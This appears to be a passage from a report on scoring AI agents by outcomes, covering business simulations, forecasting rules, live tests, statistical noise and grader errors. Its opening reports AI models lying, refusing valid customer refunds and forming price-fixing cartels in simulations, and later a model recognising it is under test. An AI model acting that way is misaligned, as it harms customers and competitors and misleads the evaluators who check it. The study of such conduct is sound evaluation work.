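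It is less clear whether cheating raises earnings. The top earner did not lie, and Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, earned about a third less than Astra. Within the Claude family, better conduct has twice come with lower earnings. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deception but performed worse than its predecessors. Bad conduct then returned with Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

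These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of cheating, because the models also differ in skill. A better experiment would run one model twice, once in the normal simulation and once in a version that pays valid refunds automatically and blocks messages between competitors. The difference in earnings would show how much the model gained from misconduct. A developer who only wants to stop rewarding agents for refusing valid refunds can count every valid claim as an expense in the final balance, whether or not the agent paid it.

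### Who wins depends on the weights

Most companies care about more than a bank balance, and whoever combines several results into one score partly decides which agent ranks first. One example is Back Bay Battery, a simulation of a battery maker that Allen and McDonald gave to 34 models. In each simulated year, the player chooses sales forecasts, prices and research spending. The established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but foreign competition cuts into its sales around year 4. The emerging battery needs several years of steady research before many customers want it, after which its sales can grow very quickly.

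Allen and McDonald measure three results: total profit (P), total revenue (R), and revenue from the emerging battery in the final year (E). They leave E out of R to avoid counting the same money twice. Then they rescale each result so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1, and take the average:

x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

score = (P′ + R′ + E′) / 3

Two invented models show what the weights do. One protects the established business, and the other invests in both.

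| Model | P′ | R′ | E′ | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The balanced model ranks first when all three results have equal weight. If profit has more than about 41% of the weight and the other two results share the rest equally, the cautious model scores higher than the balanced one.

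Equal weights also favor revenue over profit, because two thirds of the score goes to two revenue results that mostly rise and fall together. Across the models' runs, final-year revenue from the emerging battery had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to its weights and recommend reading it alongside the separate results.

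The rescaling can change the ranking too. Suppose the best run so far earned $100 million from the emerging battery, and then a new model earns $400 million. If the lowest run earned nothing, every earlier model's E′ falls to a quarter of its old value. The balanced model's score drops to 0.37 and the cautious model's to 0.40, so they swap places even though neither has played again. A developer can prevent this by fixing the highest and lowest values in advance.

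Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who spent one to two hours on the exercise. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored highest of the models and beat the average student. The students had an advantage because their course covered the choice between an established technology and a new one. They also played at home, so some may have broken the rule against using AI.

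### Why some later models scored lower

GPT-5, one of the later models that neglected the emerging battery, explained one of its decisions as a pause in research "due to long lead times". That reason is defensible if the goal is profit over eight years, and the instructions contained no goal, only a request for the year's strategic decisions.

Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had assumed a different goal by rerunning them with an instruction to maximise revenue from the emerging battery while keeping the existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the best scores under the original instructions. o3-mini did much worse because it spent too heavily on the new technology and was fired in the simulation for its losses. The unstated goal seems to explain only part of the later models' low scores. Telling the models the exact scoring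 formula would have been a cleaner test.

Dismissal explains some of the rest. The standard mode ends the game if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or if the company loses money three years in a row. Several later models were dismissed early and so had fewer years to earn revenue. In an easier mode without dismissals, GPT-5 and o3 still did well on profit and poorly on the new technology.

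In the easier mode, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, moved into first place, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than before. Much of o3-mini's original success had come from cautious pricing, which reduced its risk of dismissal, rather than from bold investment. These results make it hard to accept the paper's broader suggestion that newer models have become worse at strategy, since at least one of them did very well once a bad sales forecast could no longer end the game.

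The paper's last runs, in December 2025, included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 but no model from 2026. They therefore do not show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would also neglect the emerging battery.

### Scoring forecasts

An agent's decisions depend on what it expects to happen. A developer can score those expectations by asking the agent for probabilities and later comparing them with what happened. This requires a set of questions with deadlines and a reliable source to settle each one, but no artificial world. A question about whether a supplier will deliver by Friday takes days to settle, while one about whether a new product will be profitable may take years.

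A scoring rule turns a stated probability and a result into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to state the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score:

penalty = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

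p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecaster's answer. The first is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating p.

Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver on time. If it says 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound more confident raises this to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

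A rule can look just as reasonable without being proper. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between f and o. An agent that believed an event was 70% likely would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for honestly answering 70%, but only 0.30 for answering 100%. It would do best by claiming certainty about everything it thought more likely than not.

The p(1 − p) term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across questions. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25. If the chance is 95%, the expected penalty is less than 0.05. A developer should therefore give all agents the same questions and not let them skip the difficult ones.

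One agent can forecast more accurately than another and still make a worse decision. The 100-dollar ticket has a 40% chance of paying 300 dollars, and buying it makes sense whenever the chance of winning is above one third. An agent that puts the chance at 70% correctly buys the ticket, even though its expected Brier penalty is 0.09 higher than a perfect forecaster's. If the agent instead puts the chance at 30%, its expected penalty is only 0.01 higher than a perfect forecaster's, but it wrongly declines the ticket. Forecast scores suit decisions where the main difficulty is estimating probabilities accurately, but scoring the action is better when the action matters more.

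The safest questions concern events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, a live forecasting benchmark, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models respond. With past events, the answer may be in a model's training data, and a model with internet access may find it in an article published after the event.

### Real money and real customers

A live test has real customers and competitors, so developers don't have to simulate them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own business ideas and try to make as much profit as they can. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, which began on November 30, 2026. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a way to take payments, a website and email. The rules banned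 unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, which also meant that results arrived quickly.

All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 |

Astra came first without selling anything, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models, so over 77 hours the score mostly measured how little each model spent. Advertising costs money immediately, but a new business may need weeks or months to find customers. Claude's 11 sales may be an early sign of better ideas, but one of its businesses, which printed funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503.

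A longer test gives sales time to grow, but the developer usually changes the agent during the test. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run real shops in its offices. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase. But during the experiment Anthropic also gave the agent customer-management software, added a second machine in San Francisco, opened others in New York and London, and kept changing how the system worked. The profit figures alone therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from better decisions by Claude. To find that out, Anthropic would have had to keep some shops on the old setup.

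People can also do part of an agent's work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents at the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, and Andon Labs staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. An agent can have high sales and still lose money if it sells goods for less than it paid.

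Live trading avoids some of these difficulties. Prices are the same for everyone, so a developer can compare several agents on the same days. If the agents trade small amounts, their orders hardly affect the market, so simulated trades at live prices risk no money and give nearly the same information as real ones. Real orders are still worth testing before release because they expose delays, fees and failed transactions that a simulation may leave out.

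Live tests make the most sense as a late check on an agent that has already done well in other tests. They suit decisions whose mistakes are small and reversible, such as how to stock a shelf. An agent that approves loans or sets medical priorities could harm real people long before its score showed a problem.

### Choosing between them

The outcome should be close to what the organisation wants. A simple check is to find the easiest way to raise the score and ask whether the organisation would be happy with it. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the easiest way is to spend nothing. In Vending-Bench 2, it may be to ignore refund requests.

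Delay is often a reason to score a stand-in instead of the outcome itself. The value of a company's research may appear only after many years, so Back Bay Battery uses final-year revenue from the emerging battery as a stand-in for what the company could earn later. The result is available at the end of the game, but it relies on an assumption about the future that the game never tests. A developer who has to choose between two agents this week will often need a similar stand-in, which is worth checking occasionally against the slower result it replaces.

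Cost limits how often the developer can repeat a test. One simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in model usage with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs. Six runs with Astra cost almost $4,900. Back Bay Battery has at most eight rounds of decisions, and Allen and McDonald ran hundreds of games. A cheaper and slightly less realistic test may be better if it allows enough runs to separate skill from luck.

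The score must also be sensitive to the agent's decisions. A simple first check is to run an agent that does nothing. In Vending-Bench 2, such an agent could pay the daily fee for 250 days and would then go bankrupt, far behind Astra's $15,515. Agents could also score much higher than Astra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. This is a rough guide, calculated from about $206 a day for 302 days rather than taken from a person's actual result.

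A sensitive total may still reveal little about individual decisions. A final balance reflects thousands of choices, so a developer cannot tell from a low balance alone whether the agent overpaid suppliers, chose unpopular products or set bad prices. Recording the average purchase price and the number of days with empty shelves would help the developer find the problem without changing the main score.

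Finally, the agent should not already know the answer. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials, so they disguised the game before testing anyone. They called the company EnergyCo, renamed the technologies and customers, and rewrote the background text. When they asked the same six models about the EnergyCo simulation, none gave useful advice.

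This check is reassuring, but it tests only whether a model recognises the new name. A model that reads the full game might still recognise its structure, with one declining battery, one promising battery and eight years of dividing money between them. Asking each model after a game whether the situation seemed familiar would be a useful extra check.

Familiarity with a benchmark doesn't always raise a model's score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a normal level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were not real. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices,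 and it bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, or it may have been worse at running the business. A developer could investigate by changing the names and the type of shop, then checking whether the model still suspects a test and whether it earns more when it doesn't.

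## Separating good decisions from good luck

An agent that keeps buying the 100-dollar ticket gains 20 dollars a time on average, but a single result has a standard deviation of 147 dollars. After n tickets, the average gain has a standard error of 147/√n. The usual 5% test requires an average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which takes:

n = (1.96 × 147 / 20)² = 208 tickets

With 208 tickets, the chance of passing the test is only about 50%, because the observed average falls below 20 dollars about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes 424 tickets, roughly twice as many, because 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the calculation.

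Outcome noise is variation in results that comes from chance rather than the quality of the decision. Some of it comes from the environment, such as price movements or a slow week for drink sales. Some comes from other players, such as opponents in a game or an agent's simulated customers and suppliers. The rest comes from the agent, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may make a good choice on one run and a poor one on the next. Those differences in choice are real, but they make a single run a poor guide to how well the agent usually decides.

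### How much a rerun changes the score

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the agent's part of the noise almost in isolation, because their benchmark involves no markets or opponents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automated tests check the agent's fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem. This gave them 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt.

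The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran each agent once could easily mistake a difference of two or three points for progress. The standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, is a better measure of this variation than the gap between best and worst, which tends to grow with the number of runs.

A model's total score can stay fairly steady across attempts even when its results on individual problems change a lot. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

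With the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the normal setting for all six pairs of model and scaffold. Changing the temperature also changed the agent being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average with the other scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run and checking the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole folder and succeeded.

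### How long a trading record has to be

Trading adds the noise of the market. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over T days is roughly:

SE = √((1 + SR²/2) / T)

The formula comes from the economist Andrew Lo. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) found that a more elaborate estimate is usually close to his when a strategy's trading signal is weak.

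Suppose an agent has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1, which is about 1.6 a year and would be excellent for a fund manager. After 50 days, the standard error is √(1.005/50) = 0.14, larger than the ratio itself. For the ratio to stand 1.96 standard errors from zero, the record has to last:

T = 1.96² × 1.005 / 0.1² = 386 days

That is about a year and a half of trading. An 80% chance of detecting the agent's skill requires about 790 trading days, or just over three years.

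Zero is also an easy target to beat, since an agent can do so by holding shares in a rising market. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) explains that a target closer to the observed ratio requires a longer record. Showing that a daily ratio of 0.1 beats a target of 0.05 takes about six years, four times as long as showing that it beats zero.

Real tests are often much shorter. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models trade US stocks for 50 days in autumn 2025. Their Sharpe ratios, which appear to be annualised, ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. An annualised ratio measured over 50 days has a standard error of about 2.25, so the gap between the best and worst models was smaller than one standard error.

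This is a little unfair to the benchmark, because the agents traded the same stocks on the same days and shared much of their luck. But even if their returns had a correlation of 0.95, 21 equally skilled agents would typically finish with a gap of about 1.9 between the best and worst, compared with the observed gap of 2.04. *LiveTradeBench* argues that the agents were not guessing, because returns generally fell when it applied their decisions several days late. In the stock market, however, a two-day delay slightly improved returns.

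Longer tests still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) had six models trade through three periods of US stock prices, each about a year long. The 95% confidence interval for one run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, as Lo's formula predicts. Returns from two runs of the same model with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, and the best model's figure came from a single run.

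Jackson Wang also estimated each run's alpha, which is the return left over after accounting for the market and for styles such as holding fast-growing companies. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any one run, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year and only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. The average across all the runs was estimated more precisely, at −2.3% a year with a confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably added nothing by picking stocks.

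### When a biased judge beats a noisy outcome

Outcomes can be so noisy that a flawed judge gives a better estimate of an agent's quality. To compare the two, a developer can use the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of independent episodes.

Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.1 and its grades have a standard deviation of 0.3 between episodes. The outcome score has no bias but a standard deviation of 1.0. With these invented figures, the errors are:

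| Episodes | Judge (0.1² + 0.3²/n) | Outcome (1.0²/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| 91 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

The judge is more accurate below about 91 episodes and less accurate above that. This crossing point is the difference between the two variances divided by the squared bias, or (1.0² − 0.3²) / 0.1². Because the bias is squared, halving it to 0.05 raises the crossing point to 364 episodes, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the crossing point to about 23.

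This works only if the episodes are independent. A hundred runs through the same month of prices share that month's luck, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent episodes.

A judge's bias cancels out when comparing two agents if it affects both equally, so the judge in this example is more accurate than outcomes for any number of episodes. But if the judge's bias is 0.1 higher for one agent than for the other, outcomes become more accurate after about 182 episodes per agent.

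In practice, the developer rarely knows the bias and has to estimate it from decisions with reliable labels.

### Running more episodes

The simplest remedy for outcome noise is to run more episodes, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents at the 5% level, each agent needs about:

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of one run's score. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each of those runs covers all 500 problems, so even the two-point comparison needs 4,500 attempts per agent.

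Repeating the same tasks is not the same as adding new ones. If an agent attempts 50 airline tasks a hundred times each, the developer learns very precisely how it handles those 50 customers, but the next 50 may be harder. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between attempts at the same task

Suppose a developer compares two agents task by task, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.04 between tasks and 0.20 between attempts at the same task. With 50 tasks and one attempt each, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 percentage points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to √(0.06/50), or 3.5 points. More attempts at the same 50 tasks can't reduce it below √(0.04/50), or 2.8 points, so getting below that requires more tasks.

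When models were compared on the same questions in Sida Wang's data, most of the remaining variance usually came from differences between attempts, so repeating attempts is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, comparing models question by question and averaging several attempts cut the typical standard error of the difference between two models' scores from 6 points to 1 or 2.

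Repeated runs can also show whether a ranking is stable. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 models each ran a simulated business ten times. Early decisions affected how much money and stock the agent had later, so small differences could grow. *Business Arena* randomly split each model's runs into two groups of five and ranked the models in each group. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models led both in 98.7% of splits. This suggests that the top group is stable, but every run used the same simulated world, so the result does not show that the same models would lead in another one.

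Rerunning a task can also help identify lucky passes. *AgentLens* (2026) labeled 10.7% of the successful coding runs it examined "Lucky Passes" because the agent had, for example, retried blindly or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. But the label describes how the agent worked, not its chance of success. A careless agent might still pass nearly every time, which the developer can check by rerunning the task.

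Developers should decide on the number of episodes in advance. If they check the results as they arrive and stop once one agent is significantly ahead, every check is another chance for luck to produce a false winner. In a simulation in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) where there was no true difference, stopping at the first favourable result produced a false positive 61% of the time. A developer who wants to stop early can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary confidence intervals and have a 95% chance of all containing the true value.

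### Giving agents the same luck

A simulation can give two agents the same luck by using the same random seed for both. Each agent then faces the same customers, prices or cards, and the developer compares their results one seed at a time. The variance of the difference between agents A and B is:

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results on the same seeds. If both standard deviations are σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With separate seeds, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2σ². With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.4σ², a fifth as much, so 20 runs per agent estimate the difference as precisely as 100 runs per agent with separate seeds.

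Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where a government learned its own tax policy. Sharma compared versions with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With pairing, the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent would have widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, a range that includes no effect.

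Results from two different language models will probably be less correlated than results from two versions of the same government. A shared seed fixes the simulated world but usually not the agents' own sampling. If half the variance in each agent's results comes from its own sampling, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5, and pairing at best halves the variance of the difference. Pairing can increase the variance if the correlation is negative, for example when one agent does well in booms and the other in slumps.

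Two agents can have different luck even when their simulations use the same seed. With an ordinary random number generator, the seed fixes a list of numbers, and the simulation takes the next one whenever it needs one. Suppose one agent sends an extra email to a supplier, and the simulation uses a random number to decide how the supplier replies. Every later random event in that agent's run, such as Tuesday's demand for cola, then uses a number one place further down the list than it would have without the email.

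Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the problem in simulations of epidemics. Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

random number = g(seed, event)

The function g always returns the same number for the same inputs. If the event is "demand for cola on day 40", both agents get the same number no matter how many emails each has sent. A developer can test this by running a fixed script of actions twice, once with an extra random draw that should have no effect. If the results differ, the simulation is not giving both agents the same luck.

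Pairing also needs many seeds. If two agents play only one shared world, neither has better luck, but that world may happen to suit one agent's style.

### Replaying a decision

Pairing compares whole runs. To find out whether one particular choice was good, a developer can go back to it and try another:

1. Save the state of the simulation just before the decision.
2. Continue from there many times with the agent's actual choice, using a different seed each time.
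3. Load the saved state and continue with the alternative, using the same seeds.
4. Compare the average results.

Suppose an agent running a vending machine raised a price, and the earnings from that point on have a standard deviation of 100 dollars. If the better price earns 20 dollars more on average, the developer needs about 390 continuations of each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two choices are run with the same random seeds and their results have a correlation of 0.8, about 80 continuations of each are enough.

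The developer also has to choose what makes the decisions that follow. It can be the same agent, which is expensive and adds sampling noise, or a simple fixed strategy. Either way, the comparison measures how good the original choice was when followed by that agent or strategy. For example, raising a price might be wise if the agent will monitor its sales afterward, but a mistake if it won't.

Replay is easier in markets, because the historical record shows what an agent making small trades would have earned by buying something else. Jackson Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. The agents' 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, whereas chance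 alone would put four or five in each group.

This removes the luck of a rising market or a popular sector, and it covers more than 9,000 buys and sells. It cannot test decisions that every random version shares, such as when to sell. During the 2020 crash, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, and they were back to only 42% by the end of June. That timing cost them money, but swapping one stock for another would not show it.

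### Subtracting luck from the result

When the odds of a chance event are known, a developer can estimate how much the event helped the agent and subtract that from the result. Poker researchers have taken this furthest. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that adds a correction for each chance event:

adjusted result = result + sum of (average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it)

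Suppose the next card has a 25% chance of helping a player. Before the game, the evaluator estimated that the player's position would be worth 10 chips with a helpful card and −2 chips with any other. The average estimate before the card is dealt is therefore 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1 chip. The correction is this average minus the estimate for the card that is dealt. If the card helps and the player wins 12 chips, the correction is 1 − 10 = −9 and the adjusted result is 12 − 9 = 3. If it doesn't help and the player loses 3 chips, the correction is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the adjusted result is −3 + 3 = 0. The correction reduces the gap between the two results from 15 chips to 3.

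The corrections average to zero, because 0.25 × (−9) + 0.75 × 3 = 0. This holds even if the estimates are wrong, so bad estimates don't bias the method. An evaluator who swapped the two values would turn the win into 21 chips and the loss into −6. The average over many hands would still be right, but the results would be noisier, so it would take more hands to measure that average precisely.

AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows the probabilities behind them. It also averages over the other cards the player could have held while making the same moves. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it cut the standard deviation by 68%, so the same precision took about a tenth as many hands. The size of the reduction depends on how well the estimates fit the players. In a much smaller poker game, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both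 players used the strategy behind the estimates, but by only 48% to 75% when one of them called or raised at random.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models against a very strong poker program, with 5,000 hands per model. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a reported spread of 3. GPT-4o lost 64.9, about the same as an agent that folded whenever it could.

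Estimates of the saving on this platform vary. Provost and colleagues put it at ten times fewer hands, and *PokerSkill* (2026) puts it at thirty times fewer. Li and colleagues found a median 54-fold reduction in variance over 71,439 hands by 15 agents. By the thirtyfold estimate, matching the precision of 5,000 hands without variance reduction would take 150,000 hands and cost $10,500 to $45,000 per agent.

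Adjusting a score for luck does not reveal weaknesses that the game fails to test. The program in this benchmark does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not exploit predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every time to one who noticed the pattern.

The method also requires known probabilities. These are known for a deck of cards and for a simulated shop. The shop's developer wrote the rule for daily demand, and so could subtract the estimated value of an unusually busy week. Nobody knows the true probabilities of tomorrow's share prices, so any correction for market luck depends on a model that may be wrong.

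### How a luck adjustment can go wrong

The guarantee that corrections average to zero holds only if the evaluator chooses the value estimates without looking at the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) violated this condition deliberately, using 10,000 hands played by professionals and Pluribus, a poker program. They tuned the estimates on the same hands they were evaluating, to make the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to have won by an enormous margin, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With different tuning, they could make the results appear to prove either that every player had won or that every player had lost.

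Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the estimates before collecting the data. Li and colleagues allow the estimates to improve during the test, as long as the estimates for each hand use only earlier hands.

Estimates made in good faith can also add noise. In Pluribus's original test, the program lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT changed this to a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25, which is the basis for calling the program better than the professionals. Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. Their own estimates, learned from a small sample, gave a standard error of 99, higher than the raw result's. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced it to 75, but this weighting can bias the result if those hands tend to be unusually good or bad for the player.

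### Estimated chances of winning in Civilization V

In long games with many players, wins are too rare to reveal much. Civilization V, for example, is a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. With eight equally skilled players, each would win 12.5% of games on average, but over 28 games that win rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

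*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scored players on their estimated chance of winning throughout the game. Seven language models played 307 eight-player games, setting the overall strategy while the game's built-in AI moved the units. The researchers added 244 games without language models and trained statistical estimators on all 551. Each estimator used the state of the game on a given turn, including technology, economy and military strength, to predict each player's probability of winning.

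They averaged each player's probabilities over a game, giving more weight to later turns, and divided each average by the strongest player's. If the eventual winner was not in first place, they corrected the standings to put it there. After adjusting for the advantages of particular civilisations, they combined the standings from all the games into ratings like those in chess.

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates in three ways, first by testing predictions on games that the estimator had not seen. The chosen estimator had a Brier score of 0.079, compared with 0.109 for always giving each player a one-in-eight chance. It gave a winner a higher probability than a loser 86.5% of the time. The game's own score ranked the winner higher 82.5% of the time and was especially poor at predicting wins that did not come from conquest.

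Chen and colleagues then looked at which information the estimator relied on. Growth, score and influence mattered, as a player of the game would expect, but measures of war mattered little, even in games won by conquest. They suggest this is because the in-game score already reflects military strength, and because an estimator that sees one turn at a time can't follow the course of a war.

Finally, they compared seven estimators, whose ratings of the players had an average correlation of 0.925, so the ratings do not depend much on the choice of statistical method. This agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the estimators learned from the same games and could make the same mistakes.

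The built-in AI had a rating of 1500, and no language model reliably beat it. Kimi K2.5, with a second model summarising the game for it, was rated 1503. An agent that chose technologies and policies at random was rated 1339. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, but others took 50 to 60. Qwen 3.5 reached about 1550 after a few strong early games and later fell to around 1425.

These estimates reduce outcome noise but bring back bias. AIVAT keeps the real result and adds corrections that average to zero, so poor estimates make it less precise without biasing it. CivBench largely replaces the result with the estimate. If the estimator undervalues war, an agent that fights well will get too low a standing, however many games it plays. The estimator also learned how past players turned strong positions into wins, and a new agent may play differently. When Chen and colleagues split the games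 into those with and without language models, trained the estimator on one group and tested it on the other, its Brier score worsened from 0.079 to 0.085.

In 146 of the 551 games, the player with the highest estimated standing did not win. A late surprise, bad luck or a fault in the estimator could explain this. The correction for winners had little effect on the ratings, since the top ten places stayed the same without it.

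A developer can look for bias by comparing each agent's estimated chances of winning with its actual wins. Suppose that halfway through each of 100 games, the estimator gives an agent a 15% chance of winning on average, and the agent wins 25. The standard error is at most 3.6 points, so the ten-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Either the estimator undervalues the agent's positions or the agent is unusually good at finishing games. In both cases, its rating would be too low.

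## Checking that the outcome score measures the right thing

More episodes and better adjustments for luck make a score more precise, but they don't fix a faulty scoring rule. If a task's answer key is wrong, the check will fail every agent that gets the task right, on every run.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench. A customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708, and it makes all the right changes to the database. The check fails the agent because its reply does not contain "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer is cancelling.

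Three experts reviewed 496 runs for this audit and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them. The verdicts were wrong on 51 of 312 runs (16%) in the two benchmarks that mainly use fixed rules, and on 41 of 184 (22%) in the two that use LLM judges. The tasks differed, so these rates don't fairly compare rules with judges, but they show that rules can often be wrong.

### Good results that the check rejects

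An answer key usually describes one way to succeed, but agents find others. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. In one task, agents must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers correctly in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

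Across five benchmarks, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. The table shows each agent's success rate on WebArena, one of the five, according to three graders.

| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
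| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules lowered Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen's by only 4, which put Qwen above GPT-4o. The judge was too generous, but it also wrongly ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. With at most 100 tasks per agent, GPT-4o's nine-point lead over Qwen in the experts' scores is uncertain. However, all three graders scored the same runs, so chance in the agents' behaviour cannot explain why the graders disagree.

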